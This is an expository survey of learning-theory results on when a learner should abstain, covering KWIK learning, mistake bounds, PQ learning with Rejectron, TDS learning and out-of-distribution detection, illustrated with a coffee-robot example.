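In the older *mistake-bound model*, the learner must answer every time and finds out whenever it was wrong. The adversary still picks the inputs, and the goal is to make few mistakes in total. Any KWIK learner for yes-or-no questions becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses instead of abstaining. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound far larger.

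The *Littlestone dimension* measures how hard a hypothesis class is to learn in the mistake-bound model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) defines it as the largest number *M* such that every online learner must make at least *M* mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, use an equivalent definition based on *mistake trees*. Each branching point is an input that an adversary can present to the learner. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite label and follows that branch to the next input. Realizability requires that some hypothesis in the class agree with every label along the path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path has such a hypothesis.

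The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes no more mistakes than this minimum. For each input, it predicts the label that would leave the version space with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. Later work, described in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), extended the result to more than two possible labels, so it also covers an agent that chooses among several actions.

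Suppose the coffee robot's fill limit is a whole number from 1 to 100 percent. A robot that always guesses the answer implied by most of the remaining possible limits makes at most six mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. A robot that must never be wrong may abstain up to 99 times, because it can face fill levels of 1 percent, 2 percent, 3 percent and so on, and each "pour" label rules out only one possible limit. If the limit is set in steps of a hundredth of a percent, the maximums are 13 mistakes and 9,999 abstentions.

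Without rounding, thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension and no KWIK bound. Linear functions also form an infinite class, but they need only *d* abstentions because each true value is an exact number that can determine an unknown weight. A threshold label shows only which side of the cut-off the input is on.

Li and colleagues' example of an exponential gap is the class of conjunctions, rules that hold when every condition on a list holds. Suppose a robot may start a machine only if certain of its 40 switches are on and certain others are off, and the remaining switches don't matter. A mistake-bound learner starts with all 80 possible conditions and predicts "no" unless every condition left on its list holds. When a "no" is wrong, the learner deletes the conditions that the permitted case violates. The first mistake removes 40 conditions, and each later one removes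 at least one more. With *n* switches, the learner therefore makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, or 41 here.

A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions for the same class. If the 40 switches are grouped into 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rules that require one particular switch from each pair to be on. The adversary can present only cases with exactly one switch on in each pair, so that every case satisfies exactly one of these rules. Each "no" label then eliminates only one rule, and the learner may have to abstain more than a million times before it finds the right one.

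Balsubramani calls the requirement of absolute certainty "excessively strong" because of a similar example. How excessive it is depends on which errors do harm. In the switch problem, the learner wrongly predicts "no" in all 41 mistakes, because its list of conditions is always at least as strict as the true one. If "no" means leaving the machine off, the mistake-bound learner never starts the machine when it shouldn't. It needs only 41 corrections, but for each one someone has to notice that the machine could have run.

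### Permitting a few mistakes

Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of refusals. In the earlier example with one fragile object among a thousand, a robot that must never break anything may have to ask about 999 objects. A robot that assumes every object is sturdy breaks the fragile one but never asks.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give a general method for a finite hypothesis class H. When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space support each answer. If fewer than √|H| support the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Each abstention removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its first mistake. After a mistake, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain, and the learner runs the enumeration algorithm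 on those. For a class of a million hypotheses, the total is at most 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 for enumeration alone.

Sayedi and his co-authors compare the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions to a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which a dropped egg survives. With only one egg, the safe method is to go up one floor at a time. With two, the person can skip several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then check the skipped floors one by one with the second. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake. With *k* permitted mistakes, their bound is (*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1)) abstentions, which for a million hypotheses is 300 when *k* = 2 and 60 when *k* = 5.

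Zhang and Chaudhuri found the best worst-case guarantee a deterministic learner can have on yes-or-no questions, and an algorithm that achieves it. Their *extended Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention that an adversary can force on a learner allowed at most *k* mistakes. For classification without noise, setting *k* = 0 gives the measure that Li and colleagues lacked. The algorithm answers if the version space is unanimous. Otherwise, it computes the worst future total after each of its three options (yes, no or ⊥) and picks the option with the smallest total. Once it has used up its permitted mistakes, it abstains whenever the version space isn't unanimous.

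For the robot with 100 possible fill limits, their formula gives:

| Mistakes permitted | Worst-case number of mistakes and abstentions together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 6 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from permitting the first mistake. For some infinite classes, though, permitting a few mistakes doesn't help at all. Suppose the robot may meet any number of different objects, and up to five of them are fragile. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner permitted five mistakes never has to abstain, but one permitted only four may have to abstain an unlimited number of times.

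These algorithms must consider every remaining hypothesis, which takes too long if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and his co-authors give a faster one for rules of the form "raise the alarm if any of certain sensors is on", where the learner doesn't know which of the *n* sensors matter. Suppose none of the sensors already known to matter is on. If two or more undecided sensors are on, the learner guesses "alarm", and a wrong guess shows that none of those sensors matters. If only one is on, it abstains, and the label shows whether that sensor matters. Its mistakes are all false alarms, and if it makes *M* of them, it abstains at most *n* − 2*M* times.

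A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit how bad each one is. The adversary determines when the learner errs, and the single permitted mistake may be the most harmful one possible. Permitting mistakes makes sense for a robot that might break a cup, but Taylor and her co-authors require zero significant mistakes. These results also assume more feedback than KWIK does. The learner sees the true label in every round, even when it answers, so it always finds out when it has made a mistake.

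### When every surviving hypothesis is wrong

Under the KWIK protocol, a learner may never discover that its class does not contain the true rule. Suppose the coffee robot must decide which objects it may push aside. Its class has ten rules of the form "push the object if it weighs less than *a* grams", with *a* = 100, 200, …, 1,000. The correct rule is to push objects that weigh less than 600 grams and are not made of glass.

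1. The robot meets a 300-gram sponge. The ten rules disagree, so it abstains, and its owner tells it that pushing is fine. The limits from 400 to 1,000 remain.
2. It meets a 700-gram iron pan, abstains again and learns that it should not push the pan. The limits 400, 500, 600 and 700 remain.
3. It meets a 250-gram glass vase. All four remaining rules give the answer "push", so the robot pushes the vase over.

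The robot receives no label after the third step because it did not abstain, so its version space stays the same and it will push the next light vase too. With a label, it would have deleted all four rules, and the empty version space would have shown that the true rule was not in the class.

Further questions don't necessarily help. Suppose the robot then meets a 500-gram glass jug. The four rules disagree, so it abstains, and its owner correctly tells it not to push. The owner's reason is that the jug is glass, but the robot's rules depend only on weight, so it deletes the limits 600 and 700. It now refuses to push a 550-gram tin, which would be harmless, and still pushes light vases.

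The limit on abstentions makes this worse. Li and colleagues require the limit to hold even if the true rule is outside the class, though the answers need not be accurate in that case. The robot with ten rules can therefore abstain at most nine times, after which it answers every question, even if all ten rules are poor.

A designer can reduce the risk by adding hypotheses. Ten more rules of the form "push the object if it weighs less than *a* grams and is not glass" would have made the robot abstain at the vase and raised the maximum number of abstentions only from 9 to 19. Li and colleagues also show how to combine KWIK learners for quite different classes. The combined learner abstains if any of its parts abstains or if two of them disagree, and it discards any part that gave a wrong answer. Without noise, a combination of *k* learners abstains at most *k* − 1 times more than the sum of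 their individual bounds. Adding classes therefore raises the bound fairly little, but the designer has to anticipate that glass matters before the robot meets the vase.

#### Allowing for exceptions

Another approach, taken by Zhang and Chaudhuri, is to assume that some hypothesis in the class is correct on all but at most *l* inputs. The learner knows *l* but not which inputs are exceptions. They show that if the learner is allowed fewer than *l* mistakes, the adversary can in some cases force it to abstain without limit, even when the class contains only one hypothesis. If the learner must never err, a single possible exception is enough to cause this, because any new input could be the exception.

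If the hypothesis class *H* is finite and the learner is allowed *k* mistakes, where *k* is at least the number of exceptions *l*, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most *e*(*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1 − *l*)), where *e* ≈ 2.718. With 1,000 hypotheses and two exceptions, the bound is about 8,200 if two mistakes are allowed and 136 if four are allowed.

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes realizability for learners that predict numbers. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) summarises the 2011 model as one where some hypothesis in the class is within a distance Δ of the truth, Δ is known to the learner, and the learner's answers may be off by up to about 2Δ. Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be "substantially slower" than in the standard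 framework, even for simple problems.

For linear functions, the slowdown can be exponential. In the navigation problem, two exact costs were enough to determine a third. If each true cost can differ from the linear formula by up to Δ, the learner can infer much less about new stretches from the costs it has observed. A space with many dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Even after the learner has observed a value of zero in many of these directions, there may still be weights that give 5Δ or −5Δ in the next direction while staying within Δ of zero in all the earlier ones. A learner that has to be accurate to within 4Δ must then abstain each time. With 2,000 variables, there are more than 400 million such directions, so the learner could have to abstain that many times, compared with at most 2,000 times if the linear formula were exact.

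#### Random checks

Gangrade and colleagues keep KWIK's feedback, in which the learner sees a label only after it abstains, but they don't require the data to follow any rule in the class. Some of their candidate rules may also abstain on certain inputs. They compare the learner to the candidate that, in hindsight, abstained least often among those that made no mistakes. Such a candidate always exists because they include the rule that abstains on every input.

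Their algorithm discards any candidate it has seen make a mistake. When the remaining candidates differ, counting ⊥ as an output, it abstains with a small probability *p* and sees the label. Otherwise, it gives one of the candidates' answers. Because the rule that abstains on everything always remains, these random checks continue even when all the other candidates agree. This addresses the vase problem, but slowly. A coffee robot that asked about a random 1 percent of objects would push over about a hundred light glass objects, on average, before a question revealed the error.

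Over *T* rounds, the algorithm can limit itself to about *T*^μ mistakes and about *T*^(1−μ) more abstentions than the best error-free candidate, for a chosen μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off as *T* grows. With a million rounds and μ = ½, each figure is about 1,000, ignoring constants and the number of candidates. Including them, the explicit bound allows about 170,000 mistakes for ten candidates at 95 percent confidence. The number of mistakes may also keep growing for as long as the agent operates, and the algorithm usually commits when its candidates disagree, whereas the disagreement rule would abstain.

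### From exploration to caution

Li and colleagues developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Such an agent often does better in the long run if it sometimes takes actions that look worse now to gather information. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls these exploration actions. An agent that explores too little may get stuck on the middle route forever, while one that explores too much wastes time on routes it already knows are bad. A learner that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't can direct the agent's exploration to where it is useful.

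R-max, an algorithm from 2002, is Li and colleagues' main example. It works in an environment with a finite number of states and actions:

1. For every combination of state and action, the agent records how often each next state followed.
2. A combination counts as "known" once the agent has tried it often enough for accurate estimates, and as "unknown" until then.
3. The agent plans as if every unknown combination led to the highest possible reward.
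4. It follows the plan. Either it earns close to the best achievable reward using known combinations, or it reaches an unknown one and gains an observation.

Each transition probability can be estimated like the bias of a coin, so the number of observations needed has a limit. For 100 states and four actions, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 3,200 tries for each of the 400 state-action combinations, or 1.3 million in total, to get every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 99 percent confidence. After that, the agent has no unknown combinations left. The limit holds even though the agent's own behaviour determines which states it meets, because the KWIK bound applies to any sequence of inputs.

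An R-max agent therefore seeks out actions for which it outputs ⊥. A coffee robot running R-max would treat knocking over the vase as the most rewarding action available until the robot had tried it often enough. The agent in the navigation example is also optimistic, since it assumes that the unknown stretches are free and tries them. This optimism is reasonable when the worst outcome is a slightly longer trip.

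The theorem for R-max also offers little protection against permanent damage. It limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best policy, and the standard definition compares the two policies from the agent's current state. If a robot breaks its arm, even the best policy achieves very little from then on, so the robot's later steps count as near-optimal.

A safety design needs the opposite response, so that the agent avoids an unknown action or stops. But KWIK's limit on abstentions depends on a label after each ⊥, and in R-max the agent gets that label by trying the action. A cautious agent that doesn't try it gets no label, so its version space stays the same and it abstains again the next time it is in that state. The enumeration algorithm would still never give a wrong answer if the true rule were in its class, but |H| − 1 would no longer limit its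 abstentions. A robot that stops at the first vase would also stop at every similar vase after it.

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that receive a label only when they answer, the reverse of KWIK. In one of its examples, a voice assistant says it did not understand and so never finds out whether its best guess was right. A mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss and an abstention adds *c*. Each of *K* candidates pairs a prediction rule with a rule for when to abstain. Over *T* rounds, the learner's expected regret relative to the best candidate is at most √(2(*c*² + 1)*T* ln *K*), even when an adversary picks the inputs. For 10,000 rounds, ten candidates and *c* = 0.1, this is about 216. The regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. However, the learner can find out which predictions are right only by making some that may be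 wrong, which is acceptable for a voice assistant but not for an agent whose first mistake could be catastrophic.

If the agent must not experiment, the labels have to come from somewhere else, such as a mentor who answers each time the agent abstains. KWIK's limit on abstentions then applies again, and it also limits how many answers the mentor has to give. For the bar with 20 regulars, the mentor gives at most 379 answers. For the machine with 40 switches, the mentor could have to give more than a million, which would take about six years at one answer a minute for eight hours every day.

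## Abstaining after an arbitrary change in the input distribution

The knows-what-it-knows guarantee requires someone to supply the right answer after each refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a guarantee for unfamiliar inputs without those answers. Their learner instead receives a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment, which are usually much easier to collect. For example, a camera in a new kitchen can record how full the cups are without anyone saying when the robot should stop pouring.

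### The PQ guarantee

Goldwasser and her co-authors call their model *PQ learning*. P is the distribution of training inputs and Q is the distribution of deployment inputs. Q may be anything, including a distribution that shares no inputs with P. The correct rule *f* belongs to a known hypothesis class and stays the same in deployment. The learner receives *n* labelled examples from P and *n* unlabelled inputs from Q, and outputs a *selective classifier*, which gives each input either a label or ⊥. With probability at least 1 − δ, this classifier must satisfy

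Pr(it answers an input from Q wrongly) + Pr(it abstains on an input from P) ≤ ε.

The second term limits false abstentions on ordinary inputs. It also implies a limit on refusals in the new environment, which depends on how much that environment differs from the training one. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no inputs. The refusal rate on Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus this distance. Suppose 10 percent of scenes in the new kitchen contain objects that never appeared in training, and the rest are distributed like the training scenes. A robot that refuses 1 percent of training scenes will refuse at most 11 percent of the new ones.

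This bound can be much too high. If training fill levels are uniform between 0 and 100 percent, deployment levels are uniform between 0 and 50 percent, and the refusal rate on P is 1 percent, the distance is one half and the bound allows 51 percent refusals. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that the rate of refusals on inputs at most Λ times as common in deployment as in training can't exceed Λ times the refusal rate on P. No fill level in this example is more than twice as common in deployment, so the agent refuses at most 2 percent of inputs.

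When P and Q share no inputs, neither bound is informative, and the robot may refuse every scene. Refusals can also mainly affect people missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that classified gender from faces and were highly inaccurate for dark-skinned people. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning at all.

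### How unlabelled inputs help

The disagreement rule abstained at every new fill level when the possible rules had the form "stop only at fill levels between *a* and *b*" and the person never stopped in any demonstration. Unlabelled inputs solve most of this problem.

Suppose the robot has 10,000 demonstrated levels, all labelled "pour", and 10,000 unlabelled levels from the new kitchen. The unknown interval must fit into a gap between two neighbouring demonstrated levels, since otherwise it would contain a level at which the person poured. The robot can therefore refuse in every gap that contains more than 100 of the new levels and pour everywhere else. The unknown interval then covers at most 100 of the new levels at which the robot pours, so the robot errs on at most 1 percent of them. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain that many new levels, and even the 100 widest gaps usually make up less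 than 6 percent of the training distribution, so the robot rarely refuses an ordinary cup.

Without the batch, the robot can't identify which gaps matter. It can't refuse in all of them, and Q may be concentrated in one where it answers incorrectly.

### Rejectron

*Rejectron*, the algorithm of Goldwasser and her co-authors, applies this idea to any hypothesis class:

1. Fit a classifier *h* to the labelled training data.
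2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the deployment batch, reject every input on which the two differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. Answer with *h* on everything not yet rejected.

In the pouring example, *h* might be "never stop". If a third of the cups in the new kitchen arrive 70.3 percent full, the rule "stop between 70.29 and 70.31" may agree with all the demonstrations but disagree with *h* on a third of the batch. Rejectron then refuses at those levels. The disagreement rule would refuse wherever any rival disagreed with *h*, but Rejectron ignores rivals that disagree with it on only a small part of the batch.

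Rejectron finds the best rival by building an artificial data set with *n* + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each accepted deployment input with the opposite of *h*'s label. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the best rival. The many copies force the rival to fit the training data, and the reversed labels favor rules that disagree with *h* on the accepted inputs.

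The proof bounds errors by using the true rule as a possible rival to *h*, since the true rule fits the training data. If *h* answered wrongly on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. The errors on the batch are therefore at most ε, and a standard argument extends this bound to future inputs from Q. The regions that Rejectron rejects contain no training inputs, so P can't give them much probability, which limits refusals on inputs from P.

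#### How much data it needs

The error rate on Q and the refusal rate on P both shrink as Õ(√(*d*/*n*)), where *d* is the VC dimension. For *d* = 10 and both rates at ε = 1 percent, *d*/ε² gives about 100,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs, before constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning with P = Q needs about *d*/ε, or 1,000 labelled examples. With its explicit constants, the theorem's formula requires about 60 million examples of each kind to guarantee at most 1 percent errors on Q and 0.5 percent refusals on P with 95 percent confidence.

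The slower rate comes from the repeated rejections. Ignoring logarithms, each round can reject a region with probability about *d*/*n* under P, and there may be 1/ε rounds, so the refusal rate on P can reach *d*/(*n*ε). With 100,000 examples, a developer could have 1 percent errors and 1 percent refusals, or 0.1 percent errors and 10 percent refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no learner can reduce the sum of the error and refusal rates below the order of √(*d*/*n*), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

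#### Adversarial batches

The guarantee on the batch also holds if an adversary picks the batch after seeing *h*. The adversary might find one image that *h* gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. A method that fixes in advance which inputs to reject will fail on every copy if it accepts the image. Rejectron uses the whole batch to determine what to reject, so it can detect the problem from the repetition.

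Goldwasser and her co-authors tested this on handwritten letters with a variant called URejectron, which decides what to reject without labels. In one test, the batch contained many copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, the classifier had learned only lower-case letters and the batch included capitals. URejectron had high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and those it rejected were mostly the repeated errors in the first test and the capitals in the second. These tests were small, but Rejectron later became the main motivation for *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

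### Putting a price on refusals

PQ learning doesn't penalise unnecessary abstentions in the new environment. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade instead assign a fixed loss α to each abstention, as Chow did, and a loss of 1 to each wrong answer. The goal is to minimise the average loss on the deployment batch.

Their method considers every rule in the version space as a possible truth. For each way of abstaining, it computes the loss under the least favourable of these rules, and it picks the way with the smallest such loss. The computation uses only the training data, the deployment batch and the hypothesis class, all of which the learner has. The expected loss is at most

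α · TV(P, Q) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*,

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose α = 0.1, the distance is 0.1, *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000. The first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.004. The first term is what a learner would pay if it knew exactly which 10 percent of inputs were new and abstained on those alone. Not knowing P and Q therefore costs very little.

The second term shrinks as *d*/*n*, much faster than the PQ rate. Kalai and Kanade avoid the lower bound of Goldwasser et al. because refusals on P no longer count separately. In the pouring example, suppose each gap between demonstrated levels contains only one new level. The disagreement rule refuses every time, for an average loss of α. The new method pours every time, because the true interval lies in a single gap, so at most one answer in the batch can be wrong.

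The method achieves the lower loss by risking that one error, so it is better suited to tasks where a mistake is minor, such as spilling coffee, than to tasks where a mistake could cause irreversible harm. The bound also covers only average loss. Guaranteeing a low loss with high probability under the same model requires an extra term of order α/√*n*, because the share of new inputs varies between batches.

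### The cost in computation

The theorems so far address how many examples are needed, not how much computing time. Rejectron's search for a rival requires fitting a data set with deliberately reversed labels, which may not match any rule in the class. Learning under arbitrary label errors, known as *agnostic learning*, is intractable in the worst case even for some very simple classes. Ordinary *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), where P and Q are the same and some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, is often much easier.

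Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as *reliable learning*, up to polynomial factors. A reliable learner looks for a rule that raises almost no false alarms, and it must catch nearly as many true cases as the best such rule in the class. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
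2. Divide the inputs into those it labels 0 and those it labels 1.
3. Within each part, use the reliable learner to find a region with many deployment inputs and almost no training inputs. Reject the region and repeat until no substantial region remains.

Kalai and Kanade use an example to show why the second step is needed. The rules are straight cuts through the centre of a circle, and the training data contains two opposite points, *u* and −*u*. The deployment data adds another opposite pair, *v* and −*v*, whose labels the training data doesn't determine. The learner should reject the new pair and keep the old one, but no cut can separate the two pairs, because every cut through the centre puts *v* and −*v* on different sides. After the division, each part contains one old point and one new point, which a cut can separate.

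Two examples suggest that PQ learning is harder than PAC learning but easier than agnostic learning. In the first, a light is on whenever an odd number of certain hidden switches are on, a rule called a parity. The results for two switch settings determine the result for their combination, much as two known road costs determined a third in the navigation problem. A learner can answer wherever the training data determines the result this way and refuse everywhere else. It refuses few ordinary inputs, because each input whose result the earlier ones don't determine adds new information, which can happen at most once per switch. But nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities when some labels are wrong, and some cryptographic systems rely on this problem being hard.

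The second example is the machine that starts only when every condition on a hidden list holds. An ordinary learner can easily learn such rules. An efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", with any number of bracketed terms. Whether such a PAC learner exists has been an open question since 1984. Efficient abstention may therefore be impossible even for a class that is easy to learn when the input distribution stays the same.

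### Rejecting the whole batch

Because deciding input by input can be hard, researchers looked for an easier option in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole deployment batch. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defined this model, called *TDS learning*. The learner sees the same data as in PQ learning. If it accepts the batch, it must output a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on Q. If P and Q are identical, it must accept with high probability. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) treats each decision to abstain in a stream of inputs as an online version of such a test.

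A coffee robot of this kind would look at a batch of scenes from the new kitchen, then either work there without refusing anything or not start at all. A single unfamiliar appliance could keep it from starting in an otherwise ordinary kitchen.

Deciding whether to accept a whole batch is, in general, no easier than deciding which inputs to refuse. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner, provided that the TDS learner works for every training distribution. If the TDS learner accepts the batch, its classifier already meets the PQ requirement with no refusals. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between *m* inputs from P and *m* inputs from Q. When the first set is replaced with the second one input at a time, at least one replacement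 must change the probability of rejection by about 1/*m* or more, which gives a weak test of whether a single input came from P or Q.

The algorithm combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into three kinds of region. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts, and the algorithm uses the learner's classifier. In others, nearly all the inputs come from Q, and the algorithm refuses. In the rest, nearly all the inputs come from P, so the algorithm can give any answer without adding much to the error on Q.

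PQ learning is computationally hard for linear classifiers under standard assumptions, so this equivalence implies that TDS learning is too. Both remain hard even when the positive and negative examples are well separated.

Klivans and colleagues also give a way around this. If the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses during training, an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers exists for every training distribution. Before seeing any deployment input, it uses these labels to locate the boundary between the classes very precisely and builds a rule that refuses only inputs too close to that boundary. For a robot, designers would have to stage the scenes it asks about and tell it what to do in each.

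### Faster algorithms for well-behaved training data

Another way to save computing time is to make assumptions about P while leaving Q arbitrary. Typical choices for P are a Gaussian distribution and independent random bits.

Early TDS algorithms of this type compared averages of simple polynomials on the two sets of inputs and rejected the batch if any differed noticeably. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a few extreme inputs can change such an average, so these algorithms may reject a batch after a tiny shift. Their TDS learners are *tolerant*, meaning that they accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most on the order of ε.

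For several classes, the same paper gives the first PQ learners that run in time polynomial in the number of input variables *d* when ε is fixed. (In the rest of this subsection, *d* is the number of variables, not the VC dimension.) The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the deployment batch than on the training data. It then finds a cut-off for the squared value above which nearly all inputs are outliers, and removes the inputs above it. For linear classifiers with noisy labels, the running time is about *d* to the power 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms and constants. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10,000, so the result matters for theory rather than practice.

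#### Iterative Chow filtering

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, weaken the assumptions and improve the bounds. Their method makes two assumptions about training:

- P is *hypercontractive*, which roughly means that polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their average. Gaussian distributions and independent bits qualify.
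- Every rule in the class has *sandwiching polynomials*. One never exceeds the rule's 0-or-1 output, the other never falls below it, and the average gap between them on P is small. Earlier work needed the average *squared* gap to be small, which can require far more complex polynomials.

The algorithm fits a classifier to the labelled data. It then searches for a polynomial whose average over the deployment inputs that the classifier labels 1, or over those it labels 0, is too large compared with its average over the training inputs given the same label by the classifier. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial's values are most extreme and repeats the search until no such polynomial remains. Each step removes at least *R* times as much of the deployment distribution as of the training distribution *P*, so the algorithm refuses less than about 1/*R* of *P*. Because the polynomials enclose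 the true rule, the classifier's error on accepted deployment inputs is at most about *R* times its training error, plus a small term.

With a permitted refusal rate of η = 1/*R* on P, the error on Q is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and deployment errors of the rule that does best on both together, and opt is the lowest training error in the class. Under realizability and pure covariate shift, all three are zero and only ε remains. If all three are 1 percent and η is 10 percent, the bound is 21 percent plus ε. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues found cases where a 1 percent mismatch forces errors or refusals on the order of 10 percent.

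For DNF formulas of size *s* on independent, evenly distributed bits, the running time falls from about *d* to the power √*s* to *d* to the power log² *s*. If we ignore hidden factors and use base-2 logarithms, the new exponent stays lower only once *s* passes 65,536, where both are 256. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials. For a robot, the larger obstacle is the assumption that P consists of independent random bits, which are a poor model of a kitchen.

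### Without inputs from deployment

Developers often have to build a detector before they have any data from the new environment. In *out-of-distribution detection*, the learner trains only on ordinary inputs. In deployment, it receives a mixture of ordinary and new inputs, and must classify the ordinary ones and flag the new ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, for any non-trivial hypothesis class, no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for all distributions. One reason is that the same input may come from either the training distribution or a new one. The best response then depends on how common new inputs are, and the training data contains no information about that.

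Even if new inputs never overlap with ordinary ones, a learner may be unable to detect them from training data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows this with a class of rules, of VC dimension 1, that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. In the example, all new inputs equal the excluded number. No finite training sample reveals which number that is, and a learner that flags every number it hasn't seen will also flag nearly all ordinary inputs. Given a batch of inputs from deployment, the learner would see the same number repeatedly and could reject it, as Rejectron does.

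Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In *uniform* learning, a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. In *non-uniform* learning, the learner eventually succeeds, but nobody can state in advance how many examples it will need. Their main results, all without overlap, are:

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
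|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| New inputs are at least a known distance from ordinary ones | Possible | Possible if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| Ordinary or new inputs have a sufficiently smooth density | Possible | Possible under the same size limit |
| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| The region is convex and ordinary inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible |

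In the second row, the learner draws a ball around each training input, with the known distance as its radius. It accepts everything inside the balls and flags the rest, so it never accepts a new input. But in *k* dimensions, covering a ball-shaped region ten times as wide as these balls takes at least 10^*k* of them. In ten dimensions, a robot would need at least five billion examples to accept half of such a region.

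Fang and colleagues also show that a learner can succeed by accepting the inputs it has seen and flagging all others if there are only finitely many possible inputs, ordinary and new inputs do not overlap, and the class contains almost every possible rule. When only finitely many training distributions are possible, a learner can succeed only if, for each distribution, the class contains a rule that is nearly the best both at classifying ordinary inputs and at flagging every kind of new input that might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that a universal detector probably does not exist. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear distance between ordinary and new inputs. A developer who relies on a detector is therefore assuming that the new environment has these properties too.

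### Where the guarantee ends

PQ learning covers any change in which inputs occur, but three other kinds of change can defeat it.

**The correct answer changes.** Suppose cups reach the robot at fill levels spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and its owner taught it to stop pouring at 70. She now takes milk and wants it to stop at 50. The distribution of fill levels hasn't changed, and every rule that fits the old demonstrations still has a limit close to 70. Rejectron therefore abstains on almost no cups, and the robot wrongly pours at levels between about 50 and 70, which is 20 percent of the range. Unlabelled inputs can't be used to detect the problem, because only the labels have changed. In the bound for iterative Chow filtering, this 20 percent appears as λ_test, which no amount of data reduces.

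Rejectron can fail when the true rule is outside the class. For example, it does not protect light vases from the robot whose pushing rules depend only on weight. Suppose the robot's training objects included no glass and 30 percent of the objects in the new kitchen are light vases. The rules that fit the training data all give "push" for these vases, so Rejectron finds no disagreement and does not abstain. If the class also contained rules of the form "push if it is light and not glass", one of them would fit the training data and disagree with the learned rule on 30 percent of the batch. Rejectron would then abstain on light glass objects, even though no one had labelled a vase.

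**The inputs change again.** Rejectron accepts inputs that fall in a gap in the training data if few inputs in the deployment batch fall there. Suppose almost no cups in the batch were 70.3 percent full, so the robot pours at that level, although the right action is to stop. If a new coffee machine then leaves a third of the cups 70.3 percent full, the robot is wrong on all of them. In general, the error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new deployment distributions.

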